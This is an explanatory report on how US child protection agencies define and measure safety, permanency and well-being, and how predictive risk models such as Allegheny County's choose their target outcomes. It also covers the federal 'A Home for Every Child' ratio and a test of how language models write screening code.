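# Safety, permanency and well-being in child protection, and the outcomes that algorithms are built to predict

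## How a child protection case runs and how a model is given an outcome to predict

Child protection, which Americans usually call child welfare, is the work of identifying and protecting children whose parents or other carers abuse or neglect them. In the United States, states or their counties run the system, and the federal government pays part of the cost, with conditions. An agency can offer a family help, investigate the family, or ask a court to remove the child. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline staff a predictive risk model, a statistical model that scores a child or family on the chance that a particular event will later appear in the records.

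People disagree about which event such a model should predict. Federal reviewers judge agencies mainly on whether children stay safe and end up in lasting homes, and much less on how their lives go otherwise. Developers train models on agency records, which also cover safety and lasting homes more than the rest of children's lives. Following a single case helps show what those records contain.

### From the first call to leaving care

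Tess is a fictional five-year-old who lives with her mother. Her case broadly follows the process described in *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), a factsheet from the federal Children's Bureau, though details vary by state.

One winter, Tess's teacher calls the child abuse hotline because Tess keeps arriving at school hungry and without a coat. Anyone can make a report like this, called a referral, but most come from people whom state law requires to report, such as teachers. A hotline worker, in some places together with a supervisor, then screens the referral by deciding whether the agency will investigate. They decide that the teacher's account doesn't meet the state's legal definition of neglect, so they screen it out. This is common, as American agencies screened in 47.1 percent of the estimated 4.365 million referrals they received in the fiscal year that ended in September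 2024, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentator's blog post.

Fourteen months later a neighbor reports that Tess spent a whole evening alone in the apartment. This time the agency screens the referral in, and a caseworker visits within days, talks to Tess, her mother and her teacher, and has to make a finding. "Substantiated" means that the agency believes maltreatment, as state law defines it, took place. "Unsubstantiated" means that the evidence was too weak or that the events did not meet the definition. The mother says a cousin was there. The caseworker cannot show otherwise, enters "unsubstantiated" and closes the case. (In some states the agency could have sent a low-risk case like this one down another track, often called alternative response, where a caseworker works out what help the family needs and nobody makes a finding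 at all.)

In the twenty-seventh month after the teacher's call, police find the mother unconscious from an overdose with Tess in the next room. The caseworker takes Tess to her aunt that night and substantiates neglect at the end of the investigation. After substantiating neglect, an agency may close the case, offer services that the family can refuse, or go to court, so substantiation does not by itself remove a child from home. In Tess's case, the agency goes to court, and a judge affirms the removal. At this stage, judges also order family visits and the services a parent must complete, and the Center for Justice Innovation (2022) notes that some also want to hear from the child, or appoint a lawyer or a special advocate for the child.

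Tess's placement, meaning where she lives while in care, is her aunt's home. Other children go to foster parents they have never met, or to a group home. Federal law requires a court hearing on Tess's long-term plan within twelve months of her entering care, and every twelve months after that. The first plan, as for most children, is to send her home to her mother. Her mother relapses, the judge changes the plan, and Tess leaves care twenty months after the removal, when her aunt becomes her legal guardian. In fiscal year 2025, 48 percent of children who left foster care went back to their parents, 27 percent were adopted, 17 percent went to a guardian and 6 percent grew too old for the system, according to Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026).

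Few referrals lead to foster care. In fiscal 2024, agencies received 4.365 million referrals and found 532,228 children to be victims. About 169,000 children entered foster care the following year.

### Safety, permanency and well-being

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, names three goals of federal child welfare policy: safety, permanency and well-being.

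Safety is a child's protection from abuse and neglect. Agencies usually measure it by whether anyone reports the child again, or whether a caseworker substantiates new maltreatment. If Tess lives with her aunt for three years and no one calls the hotline about her again, she counts as safe.

Permanency means a lasting legal home, through return to parents, adoption or guardianship, and stability while the child is in care. Tess's outcome was good here too, because she had one placement, with a relative, and then a guardian. A child who lived in six foster homes and turned eighteen in the last one had a poor outcome.

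Well-being is how the child's life is going. *Well-Being*, a federal resource page from Child Welfare Information Gateway, lists mental, behavioral, emotional and social functioning, as well as physical health and development. Well-being also includes schooling, relationships and the child's own account of their life. For example, a boy's well-being has improved if he barely spoke when he entered care and a year later has friends and reads at the level of his class.

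A case can meet some of these goals and fail another. Suppose that Tess is now ten. Nobody has hurt her and she has not moved, but she is failing at school, has made no friends since she changed districts, and says she is miserable. Her case is a success on safety and permanency but is going badly on well-being. The goals can also conflict, forcing a choice between them. For example, an adoption that gives a teenager a permanent family may take him away from the school and friends he depends on.

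Staff create the safety and permanency records as part of their normal work, which leaves a dated entry for every call, finding, court order and move. But to learn how Tess is doing at school or how she feels, someone has to make a point of asking.

*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) explains that state case-management systems pass many of these entries on to two federal databases. The National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) collects maltreatment reports, along with the type of maltreatment alleged, the agency's finding and the services that followed. The Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS) covers children in foster care and those adopted through the public system, and records their removals, placements, permanency plans and exits.

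The Children's Bureau's *National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS) Child File, FFY 2024* (2026) documents the case-level part of NCANDS, which has one record for each child on each investigated report. Tess would appear there twice, once for the neighbor's call and once for the overdose. The teacher's call would leave no record there because nobody investigated it. AFCARS would include her removal, her placement with her aunt and her exit to guardianship.

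### How developers train a predictive risk model

A developer starts with old cases whose later course is already on file. Allegheny County's first model is a well-documented example (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017). The research team took referrals from April 2010 to April 2014 and made one row of data for each child on each referral, 76,964 rows in all.

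Each row contains predictors, which are facts available on the day of the call. The team built more than 800 of them from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public welfare and behavioral health records. Many were counts over the previous 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. The rest of the row is a label for the target outcome, the recorded event that the model is to predict. The label is 1 if the event happened within a set time window after the call and 0 if it did not. Allegheny's window was two years.

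Next comes the fitting. The 2017 model was a probit regression, which gives every predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors and turns the sum into a probability:

P(y = 1) = Φ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

Here y is the label, the x's are the predictors, the w's are the weights, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the labels in the file most probable. The team dropped predictors that contributed little, refitted the model on fifty random samples of the data, and kept the predictors that still contributed.

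When a new call comes in, the software looks up the same predictors, applies the weights and converts the resulting probability into a score from 1 to 20. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the county's second version, in which each point on the scale covers five percent of the scored referrals, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top five percent for predicted risk. Staff see the highest score of any child on the call and still make the decision themselves.

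Fitting a model does not test whether y was the right thing to predict. If a developer replaces the y column with another column of ones and zeros, the same code runs and produces new weights and a new accuracy figure, which measures how well the model predicts the new column. Someone has to choose the column before the model is fitted. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, count this among the choices of "problem formulation" (what to predict, for whom, and from which data) and point out that a model can predict its recorded outcome accurately and still be invalid for its intended use.

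The Allegheny team considered four outcomes to predict and chose among them partly on practical grounds. They could not use substantiation, because most Pennsylvania referrals fall into a legal category in which it has no very meaningful definition. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare, since in about five years only 21 children had died or nearly died more than fifty days after an earlier referral. The team built a model for each of the other two outcomes, re-referral and placement in foster care. In the second version they dropped the re-referral model, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling the hotline.

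The team described placement as a proxy, a recorded outcome that takes the place of the thing one cares about. Criminal justice has a familiar case, which *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses as its running example: courts want to know who will reoffend, but the files show only whom the police rearrested. In Allegheny the gap shows up in the wording. The county's public page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The event in the 2019 training data was a court-ordered removal. (Whether proxies of this kind also tilt the scores against some families is a question for evidence about who gets reported and removed.)

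### One child, five possible labels

In the row for the teacher's call about Tess, the predictors are fixed, including her age, her mother's history and who made the call. Only the label depends on which outcome the developer chooses to predict. In this example, Tess never went to hospital with an injury.

| Target outcome | Label, two-year window | Label, three-year window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referred again | 1 | 1 |
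| Substantiated | 0 | 1 |
| Removed | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital injury | 0 | 0 |
| Well-being | none | none |

With a two-year window and "referred again" as the target, Tess is a positive example, and fitting adjusts the model's weights to give higher scores to children like her. With any of the next three targets, she counts as a child for whom nothing happened, and fitting lowers the scores of children like her. Adding a third year changes two of the zeros to ones, because the overdose came in month twenty-seven. The well-being row stays empty however long the window is, because nobody recorded how she was doing. A developer cannot enter a zero there, because that would be a claim about her life. The developer has to drop Tess from the training data or, if most children have the same gap, drop well-being from the list of possible targets. Allegheny's team had a milder form of this problem with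 predictors, and left out school records because the county had agreements with only some of its school districts.

A single child's record has little effect on a model's weights, but the two labels differ for many children. In the Allegheny data, 49 percent of children had a new referral within two years and 9 percent went into foster care, so the labels differ for at least 40 percent of them. The two outcomes also rank groups of children in opposite order. Children whose first referral the county had screened out were more likely than the others to be referred again (53 percent against 45) but less likely to enter care (5 percent against 13). The finished models also differed, with 71 weighted predictors in one and 59 in the other. Together they used 112 different predictors, so they shared only 18. To explain the scoring, Vaithianathan and colleagues use a hypothetical child who scores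 12 out of 20 on the placement model and 15 on the re-referral model on the same day.

After choosing the event to predict, the developer must decide which past children to learn from. The screener who took the teacher's call wanted to know what would happen to Tess if the agency did nothing. But the files include both children the agency left alone and children it investigated and perhaps helped. Where the help worked, the label is 0, and the child looks as if she had never been at risk. In the notation of Zhang and Coston, the screener needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with features X, while a model fitted to all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever the agency did. One remedy is to train only on children whose referrals the agency screened out. This works if the recorded features capture everything that influenced both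 the screening decision and the child's later risk, and if every kind of child had some chance of being screened out.

Allegheny's second version instead used only screened-in referrals, with removal as the target. Its training data would therefore exclude the teacher's call and include the neighbor's, labeled 1 because the removal followed thirteen months later.

Developers can now have a language model write their prediction code, and Zhang and Coston tested whether such code would estimate risk without intervention. They asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for child welfare screening and two other settings. When the prompt gave no hint, none of the first six models tested produced child welfare code that estimated this risk. Five newer models produced it in 23 percent of their responses, and in another 57 percent they mentioned the problem but didn't solve it in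 the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses across the three settings were correct.

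## How safety and permanency became the outcomes that agencies answer for

Most of the labels available to model developers exist because Congress or a federal department told states to collect the data. Starting in 1974, they asked for reports of abuse, then for case plans and hearings, then for adoptions, and from 2001 for outcomes. Well-being also became an official goal during this period, but without a national statistic to measure it.

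### From abuse reports to adoptions

The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974 (CAPTA) offered grants to states that took reports of suspected abuse or neglect and investigated them. To qualify, a state had to have a reporting law and give people who reported in good faith immunity from lawsuits. Referrals and findings therefore became the first events that agencies across the country had a reason to record. National totals came later, after Congress ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 1988 to set up what became the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS).

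CAPTA dealt little with what happened to children after they were removed from their homes. About 500,000 children were in foster care in 1977, according to the National Council For Adoption's *Understanding the Adoption and Safe Families Act*. Many stayed for years, moving between foster homes while nobody decided whether they would return to their parents or join a new family. Reformers called this "foster care drift". Congress responded with the Adoption Assistance and Child Welfare Act of 1980, which required agencies to make "reasonable efforts" to keep families together and subsidized adoptions of children who were hard to place. To receive their full federal grant, states also had to give every foster child a written case plan and regular reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2006).

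Federal staff then checked whether states were providing these protections. They could count plans and hearings, but a child with a complete file might still have been in care for six years. The checks came to be seen as arbitrary and as tests of policy on paper, and in 1994 Congress ordered HHS to replace them with reviews of what happened to children and families. Meanwhile, the number of children in foster care, which had fallen to 302,000 in 1980, was back to its 1977 level by 1997. In the mid-1990s, about 40 percent of children in care had been there for two years or more.

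Congress set deadlines in the Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997. GAO, its auditor, later testified that lawmakers were worried about children languishing in temporary care during long attempts to reunite them with their parents. Courts now had to hold the hearing on a child's long-term plan within twelve months instead of eighteen. Once a child had spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, the agency had to ask a court to end the parents' rights, unless it could justify an exception. (Tess, who spent twenty months in care, would have passed that mark, but a state may make an exception for a child who lives with a relative.) The timetable has worked unevenly across states. In *Freeing Children for Adoption within the Adoption and Safe Families Act Timeline*, Radel and Madden (2021) found that the share of terminations that came within 17 months of entry, roughly what the law envisages,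 ranged from 16 percent in one state to 89 percent in another.

The Act also paid states for adoptions of foster children above their previous yearly record. Congress attached no such payment to a child's health or progress at school. States earned $178 million from the adoption payments for fiscal years 1998 to 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* report on the Act. Adoptions through public agencies reached about 52,500 in 2002, nearly 70 percent more than in 1997, but the rise cannot be credited to the payments alone because the deadlines were introduced at the same time.

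Finally, Congress told HHS to publish yearly measures of each state's performance. These had to include length of stay in foster care, the number of placements and the number of adoptions, according to *Invitation To Comment on Child Welfare Outcomes and Measures* (1999), issued by the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of HHS that contains the Children's Bureau. HHS also had to use AFCARS data as far as possible, which left little room for measuring anything AFCARS did not record. HHS's *Child Welfare Outcomes 1999* set out a list of national outcomes that began with reducing repeat abuse and neglect. The Children's Bureau's *Child Welfare Outcomes 2018* had "Safety, Permanency, Well-being" on its cover but still used the same list. Two of its seven outcomes concern maltreatment, and the other five concern permanent homes, time in care, moves, and young children in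 group homes. The Bureau acknowledged that the list reflected priorities from around 1997.

### Seven outcomes, two with statistics

ACF's *Title IV–E Foster Care Eligibility Reviews* (2000) is the final rule that created the CFSR, the reviews that Congress had asked for in 1994. Reviewers judge a state on seven outcomes for children and families and seven "systemic factors", such as a working information system and staff training. A state that falls short on any of the fourteen must write a program improvement plan and can lose federal money if it does not carry out the plan.

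In the HHS brief *No States Have Ever Passed the Child and Family Services Reviews*, Abbott, Rendon and Burnszynski (2025) calculated how many states ACF found in "substantial conformity" with each outcome. The last column below shows their figures.

| Goal | Outcome (shortened) | Statewide data indicators | States in conformity, Rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Protection from abuse and neglect | 2 | 10%, 0%, 8% |
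| Safety | Children stay safely at home where possible | none | 12%, 0%, 0% |
| Permanency | Permanent and stable living situation | 5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Permanency | Family relationships and connections preserved | none | 13%, 0%, 0% |
| Well-being | Families better able to meet children's needs | none | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Well-being | Appropriate services for educational needs | none | 31%, 19%, 12% |
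| Well-being | Adequate services for physical and mental health | none | 2%, 0%, 0% |

Five of the outcomes are judged by case review alone. In the first round, a team usually reviewed 50 cases in each state, about half of them in foster care. The team read the files and interviewed parents, caseworkers, foster parents and children. A state passed an outcome if the outcome was substantially achieved in at least 90 percent of the cases it applied to. If an outcome applied only to the 25 or so foster care cases, a state failed it when as few as three cases fell short.

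States had objected in advance to the small samples and the subjectivity of the ratings, so ACF added statewide data indicators for two of the outcomes. It set the standard for each indicator at the 75th percentile of state performance, so about three quarters of states fell short of it from the start. No state met all four permanency standards in the first round.

In the 2000 rule, ACF said well-being had no indicators because neither AFCARS nor NCANDS held uniform national data that could measure it. The agency also kept the list short because nobody had tried this way of judging states, and it planned to consider more indicators later. But in the Capacity Building Center for States' 2022 *CFSR Statewide Data Indicators FAQs*, all seven indicators still belonged to one safety outcome and one permanency outcome. The two safety indicators cover repeat maltreatment and maltreatment in foster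 care. Three of the five permanency indicators give the share of children who reach a permanent home within twelve months, separately for new entrants, children already in care for one to two years, and those in care longer. The other two cover returns to foster care and moves between placements.

Tess would count as a success on most of these indicators, but as a failure on the one for new entrants, because she did not reach guardianship within twelve months. It took twenty. All seven results would be the same whether she was thriving or miserable at age ten.

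Reviewers might not notice either. The well-being outcomes are mostly about services, and in the first round reviewers rated whether the agency had assessed the family's needs, involved parents and child in planning, visited often enough, and provided for the child's schooling and health. An agency that found Tess a tutor could get a good rating while she kept failing. Reviewers also sample only cases in foster care or receiving services at home, so nobody would review her case once her aunt became her guardian and the agency closed it.

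No state has ever passed on all fourteen counts. Abbott and her coauthors put the average number passed at 5.4 in Round 1, 4.4 in Round 2 and 2.8 in Round 3, with 2.6 for the first twenty states in Round 4. This drop is poor evidence that agencies are serving children less well, because most of the points come from systemic factors. In Round 1 the average state met about 4.7 of those and only 0.7 of the seven outcomes. Between Rounds 2 and 3 the outcome average stayed at about 0.2, so the whole drop came from systemic factors. The test also got harder, because the rule raised the standard for case reviews from 90 to 95 percent after the first round.

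The underlying statistics changed less, and in both directions. In the Children's Bureau's *Changes in CFSR Statewide Data Indicator Performance Throughout Round 3*, the share of children entering foster care who reached a permanent home within a year fell from 42.6 to 37.1 percent. The share who returned to foster care improved, falling from 8.1 to 6.4 percent, and repeat maltreatment hardly changed, going from 9.5 to 9.7 percent.

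### Attempts to give well-being more weight

The Fostering Connections to Success and Increasing Adoptions Act of 2008 required agencies to keep foster children in the same school when that was in their interest, and otherwise to enroll them in a new one immediately. Each state also had to write a plan for overseeing foster children's health care, including their medication. Caseworkers had more to document, but Congress did not ask for test scores or health results. The law also provided federal money for guardianship by relatives, so its clearest effect on the existing statistics was to help more children like Tess leave care in a way that counts as permanent.

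The Children's Bureau went further in a 2012 information memorandum on social and emotional well-being. It urged states to screen children for trauma and mental health problems, assess their functioning with standard tools, and repeat the assessment to see whether treatment was helping. Of all the federal efforts, this came closest to measuring how a child's life is going, because an agency that followed it would have scores for the same child at different times. But an information memorandum only gives advice, and ACF did not add a well-being indicator to the CFSR.

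The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 let states spend federal foster care money on services to keep children out of foster care, such as parenting programs and addiction treatment. Programs must show evidence that they work, and a federal clearinghouse accepts evidence on child well-being as well as on safety and permanency. The Act sets narrower measures for reporting, requiring HHS to track the share of children served who do not enter foster care and the spending per child. A program can therefore qualify because it improved children's behavior in a trial, while a state that runs it reports whether the children entered care.

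Since 2010, the federal government has required states to survey youths in foster care at 17, and some of them again at 19 and 21, about school, work, housing and whether they have an adult to turn to. ACF has never made the answers a CFSR indicator, and because the survey starts at 17, it doesn't measure how younger children are doing.

Other countries wrote their goals differently. In England, the 2003 government paper *Every Child Matters* named five outcomes for all children: being healthy, staying safe, enjoying and achieving, making a positive contribution, and achieving economic well-being. Parliament put a version of the five into the Children Act 2004. Ministers dropped the slogan after 2010, but English councils still report health checks for children in longer-term care, and scores from a questionnaire about emotional and behavioral difficulties. The education department matches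 the same children to their school results. In New Zealand, the governing statute is the Oranga Tamariki Act 1989, and amendments that took effect in 2019 make a child's well-being and best interests the first and paramount consideration. The English returns are the more useful comparison, because a statutory duty does not by itself produce data, and the returns show that a government can routinely collect some well-being data on children in care.

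American child welfare is often described as historically focused on safety and permanency, which is close to right about what agencies counted but exaggerated about the system's stated aims. In the 2000 rule, ACF named well-being among the key goals of the 1997 Act and interpreted the 1980 law as sharing all three goals. Three of the seven CFSR outcomes are labeled well-being, and a state that failed on mental health care had to address it in its improvement plan. But no statewide figure on health or schooling ever affected a state's CFSR rating, and the case reviews covered a few dozen children per state at a time, far too few to train a model on.

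### One ratio for every state

On November 13, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, which told ACF to improve its data, including data "indicative of child well-being and safety". ACF launched a public dashboard on January 26, 2026. According to OFA Peer TA's *New Public Dashboard on State Child Welfare Performance* (2026), a notice from an ACF advice service, it covers safety and permanency. (ACF has also proposed a new survey of the well-being of children in the system, with estimates for individual states, as the Rural Health Information Hub's *ACF* (2026) notes.)

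The larger change came in ACF's *Child and Family Services Review Technical Bulletin #14* (2025), published on December 19. It offered states an alternative improvement plan built around an initiative called A Home for Every Child. A state that opts in no longer has to reach set goals on the statewide data indicators or the case reviews, and it can leave case review out of its plan. Instead, it sets goals tied to the ratio of foster homes to children and reports progress monthly. ACF still carries out the main CFSR, so reviewers will still read some case files. But case review was the only part of the system that rated well-being, and a state can now complete its plan without anyone checking again whether children's schooling and health care improved.

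The exact definition of the ratio is in ACF's *TB #14 Core Measure and Chaser Measures Analytic Technical Instructions*. The count takes place on the last day of each month:

Ratio = (homes with an active license + unlicensed homes with a child placed in them) ÷ children under 18 in foster care

The numerator includes every licensed home, whether or not a child lives there, except homes that take only people aged 18 and over. The denominator leaves out children in juvenile justice facilities but includes children on trial visits home. The homes those children are visiting count in the numerator.

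States also report four accompanying statistics, which ACF calls "chaser measures".

| Chaser measure | What the state counts | As a percentage of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintaining family connections | Children living with relatives or kin on the last day of the month | Children in care that day, leaving out trial home visits |
| Use of congregate care | Days spent in group homes, residential treatment or institutions during the month | All days that children spent in foster care during the month |
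| Recent maltreatment history | Children who also had an earlier substantiated report, decided within the previous 182 days | Children with a substantiated report decided during the month |
| Home disruptions | Homes that a child left during the month, other than by leaving foster care or starting a trial home visit | Homes with a child placed for at least one day of the month |

All four measures exclude anyone aged 18 or over, and some states call a substantiated report "indicated". The first measure is the closest to well-being, because it shows how many children live with family or people they already know. None of the four measures covers a child's health, schooling or view of their own life.

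In May 2026 nearly 20 states had joined A Home for Every Child. By July 9 all fifty had, along with Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, according to ACF's *50 States Join A Home for Every Child* (2026), which gives a national figure of 57 licensed homes per 100 children. States also compete for $7 million in prizes from October 2026 to September 2027, under the rules in ACF's *A Home for Every Child Innovation Challenge* (2026). The state with the highest ratio of homes to children wins $3 million, the second highest wins $2 million, and the two most improved states share the remaining $2 million. Most of the money therefore goes to the states with the highest final ratios, which favors states that started high.

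ACF promised a public scorecard of monthly ratios before the competition opened. In November 2026, its review portal, *A Home for Every Child*, advertised the data upload tool for states but did not mention a scorecard.

*256 Pages a Year* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) describes further cuts that ACF proposed in October 2026. The proposal would shrink the plans and yearly reports that states file, and delete the regulation that sets out the principles of the CFSR, which ACF called "unenforceable recommendations". Comments closed on November 4. An earlier edition of the rules, *45 CFR § 1355.30* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), includes the principle that services should promote "the healthy development of children and youth", which the proposal would probably delete.

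### The dispute over the ratio

Alex Adams, who heads ACF, used the same ratio when he ran child welfare in Idaho. In an article quoted in Child Welfare Monitor's *A Home for Every Child*, Adams called the old improvement plans "expensive, repetitive, punitive busywork." He said that Idaho had gone from 74 to 104 foster homes per 100 children in a year. He also said that, over the same period, the state stopped using emergency short-term placements, placed more children with relatives and used fewer group homes.

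He argues for a single number because so many parts of the system affect it. A state can raise the ratio by recruiting foster parents, keeping the ones it has, preventing removals, or getting children into permanent homes sooner. ACF leaves the choice to the states ("We're entrusting states to chart their own path," Adams told StateScoop). A shortage of homes also visibly harms children. An ACF op-ed in The Daily Signal, *Delivering on President Trump's Call to Strengthen Foster Care*, describes toddlers spending nights in office buildings and siblings living apart for lack of space. In the Heritage Foundation's *A Home for Every Child*, a former ACF official concedes that one number cannot fix the system but argues that it can refocus the system's goals.

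Child Welfare Monitor agrees that the old reviews should be dropped, but objects to nearly everything about the replacement. It points out that agencies normally count beds, because many foster homes take more than one child. The technical instructions support this objection, since a home with room for six siblings adds one to the numerator, the same as a home with room for one baby. States have to report the number of beds in each home, so ACF could have used beds instead.

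The blog also argues that many of the children now sleeping in offices and hotels have complex needs, have already been through several foster homes, and need residential treatment first. A child in treatment is counted in the ratio's denominator, but the treatment center is not counted in its numerator. The congregate care measure does not solve this problem, because it combines needed treatment with group homes used as a last resort. Idaho's record is less clear than Adams suggests, because the state partly credited a new 16-bed assessment center when it announced that it had stopped housing children in short-term rentals.

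Sarah Font, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, also noted that many states place children with relatives who have no license. Such a state could license those relatives and report far more licensed homes without gaining any new places for children. The blog added her point after publication.

A state might have 1,000 children in care, 570 licensed homes, and 200 unlicensed relatives' homes with one child in each. If only licensed homes count, the ratio is 0.57, and licensing all the relatives raises it to 0.77. Font is right about that version of the ratio. Under the technical instructions, the 200 homes already count, so the ratio is 0.77 both before and after licensing.

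Part of the problem remains, though. An unlicensed home drops out of the count when the child leaves, while a licensed one stays in until its license ends. Suppose that 50 of the 200 children go back to their parents. If the relatives' homes are unlicensed, the state now has 720 homes for 950 children, or 0.76 homes per child. If they are licensed, it has 770 homes, or 0.81 per child, even if none of those relatives would take in a stranger's child.

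ACF has also been unclear about which homes it is counting. The figure of 57 per 100 and the judging criteria for the prizes are both based on licensed homes, but the judges will use data that also include unlicensed homes. If the scorecard uses the broader count, a state could appear to have exceeded the old figure without having changed anything.

The blog's most serious objection is about safety. A state with 1,000 children in care and 570 licensed homes can reach one home per child by finding 430 more homes or by cutting the number of children in care to 570. The quickest way to cut the number may be to remove fewer children from their homes. ACF says that entries should fall "safely", through prevention, and ACF (2026) reports that it has encouraged states to use predictive models for this. The main check is the maltreatment measure, which would count some children left in danger, but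 only those with two substantiated reports within about six months of each other. An agency that became slower to substantiate reports could therefore remove fewer children and still improve its maltreatment figure.

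## What the algorithms have been built to predict

Counties and states were trying predictive models well before ACF began to encourage them. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) reports that at least 26 jurisdictions have considered or used AI tools for child protection decisions. The best-documented tools predict new maltreatment or an agency's response to it, usually within about two years. Others recommend a type of placement, and a few try to match children with families.

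### Fifty publications and their targets

For their 2020 review, Saxena and colleagues searched five digital libraries for published work of any date on algorithms in American child welfare. They combined terms such as "foster care" with terms such as "regression", "actuarial" and "machine learning", then followed up the citations in what they found. They included peer-reviewed papers and agency reports that discussed their method, predictors and outcomes in technical detail, which left 43 papers and 7 reports. The first author coded all 50 and settled doubtful cases with the coauthors.

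Each publication received one target. The review also separates publications about an actual system from those that only propose one.

| Target | Publications | Actual system | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of future maltreatment | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| Type of placement to recommend | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Features of successful placements | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Match between child and foster parents | 2 | 1 | 1 |

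Maltreatment risk is the predicted outcome in 56 percent of all the publications and in 56 percent of those about actual systems, so its large share isn't due to academic proposals.

Researchers used measures of how a child is doing as predictors, but none of the four targets is such a measure. Fifteen of the fifty publications included what Saxena and colleagues call functioning, which covers school attendance, hygiene, communication skills and the like. Ten of those were about recommending placements and only three about maltreatment risk. A developer might therefore use a boy's poor attendance to help choose between a foster home and a group home without checking whether his attendance improved after the move.

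The earliest publications, from the second half of the 1980s, were about placement rather than risk, which came to dominate later. They include one on PLACECON, a 1986 expert system. No placement studies appeared from 1991 to 2005, which Saxena and colleagues attribute to the growing interest in risk assessment. Matching models did not appear until 2015.

These are counts of publications, so they are a limited guide to what agencies use. Seven of the publications discuss one family of risk tools, Structured Decision Making, and six discuss one placement algorithm, so these two approaches make up about a quarter of the sample. A tool that scores every child in a large state counts only once if one paper describes it, and not at all if its owner never published anything. The review also includes no publications from 2020 or later.

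Saxena and colleagues remark that the system has historically attended to safety and permanency rather than well-being. They cite a 2009 article by Berger and others, which estimates how placement away from home affects children's well-being and is not a history of policy. Federal laws and reviews are better evidence for the remark, but they don't fully explain why modelers leaned toward safety far more than federal reviewers did. Most of the CFSR's statewide indicators concern permanency, yet 28 of the fifty publications predict maltreatment, and at most seven are about whether a placement works out.

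Agencies' reasons for commissioning models may partly explain what the models predict. ASPE, the policy research office of HHS, interviewed agencies and found that some had turned to predictive analytics after "an unfortunate event" and others to improve a particular performance figure. Their most common uses included estimating the risk of maltreatment, serious injury or death during or after preventive services, and forecasting repeat maltreatment. According to Washington, New York City's child welfare agency developed its first two models after two children died.

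### How Allegheny settled on removal

Allegheny County began with broader aims than predicting removal. Its 2014 request for proposals asked for tools that would make better use of its linked data, and one of its three stated aims was to improve "the overall health, safety and well-being of County residents". In mid-2015 the county and its researchers decided that the hotline was the most promising and ethical place to use a model, and the easiest place to introduce one. That decision narrowed the choice of target considerably, because the model had to predict something that would help a hotline screener decide whether to send out an investigator.

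The researchers who designed Allegheny County's screening score first decided that it should predict outcomes two years ahead. Screeners already concentrate on the allegation in front of them, so the researchers wanted the score to measure what they called "long arc risk". They followed the example of hospital models used to alert doctors to patients who are likely to be readmitted. The county's Department of Human Services published their reasoning in 2017.

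Next they asked what should follow a good screening decision. If a screener was right to leave a family alone, one would expect no new referral, no substantiated maltreatment and no serious injury. The researchers could not use substantiation or deaths as targets, for the legal and statistical reasons already described, so they were left with new referrals. (Of the 21 children who died or nearly died, screeners had screened out ten of the earlier referrals.) The researchers admitted that a family's absence from later records is a good sign only if someone dealt with the danger, since a child can disappear from the records and still be unsafe.

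Judging a decision to investigate was harder. If investigations prevent removals, good screening should lead to fewer removals among the investigated children. But if many removals would happen anyway, good screening should select those children for investigation, and removals should be common in the investigated group. The researchers took the second view. Removal was also the strongest step an agency could take, so it showed that staff had been seriously worried about a child.

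Version 1 therefore had two targets:

P(referred again within two years | screened out)

P(placed in foster care within two years | screened in)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first probability was meant to identify families whom the county could safely leave alone, and the second to identify children who needed a visit. Screeners saw only the highest score of either kind for any child on the call.

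In late 2018 the county replaced this with version 2, which dropped the first target, re-referral. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons besides the custody disputes. New referrals were only loosely connected to serious abuse. Racial disproportion was also greater at referral than at any other step in a case, so a model that predicted referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. Screening staff often didn't think calls with high re-referral scores needed investigating. Finally, when the researchers compared the scores with hospital records of children's injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the placement score.

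Removal remained the target partly because the alternatives failed. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged the concern that such a model might predict what the agency will do instead of what will happen to the child. Assessing that concern requires evidence on removal and harm. The county has kept the target since. In its 2024 summary of research on these models, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

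### Other systems

Most American agencies have used a simpler tool than Allegheny's model. In Structured Decision Making (SDM), a caseworker answers a fixed set of questions about a family, and the answers add up to a risk level. According to Allegheny County's 2024 summary, about two thirds of states use some version of SDM's risk tool.

SDM and the newer models differ much more in method than in what they predict. In California, researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom an Allegheny-style model rated riskiest with an equally large group rated riskiest by SDM. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of SDM's group. The model's group also had more children with three further referrals (29.5 percent against 12.7) and more with a substantiated allegation (33.0 percent against 12.8). The model was clearly better at finding children who would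 have a lot of later contact with the agency. All three outcomes were agency events, so the comparison could not show which tool was better at finding children whose lives were going badly in other ways.

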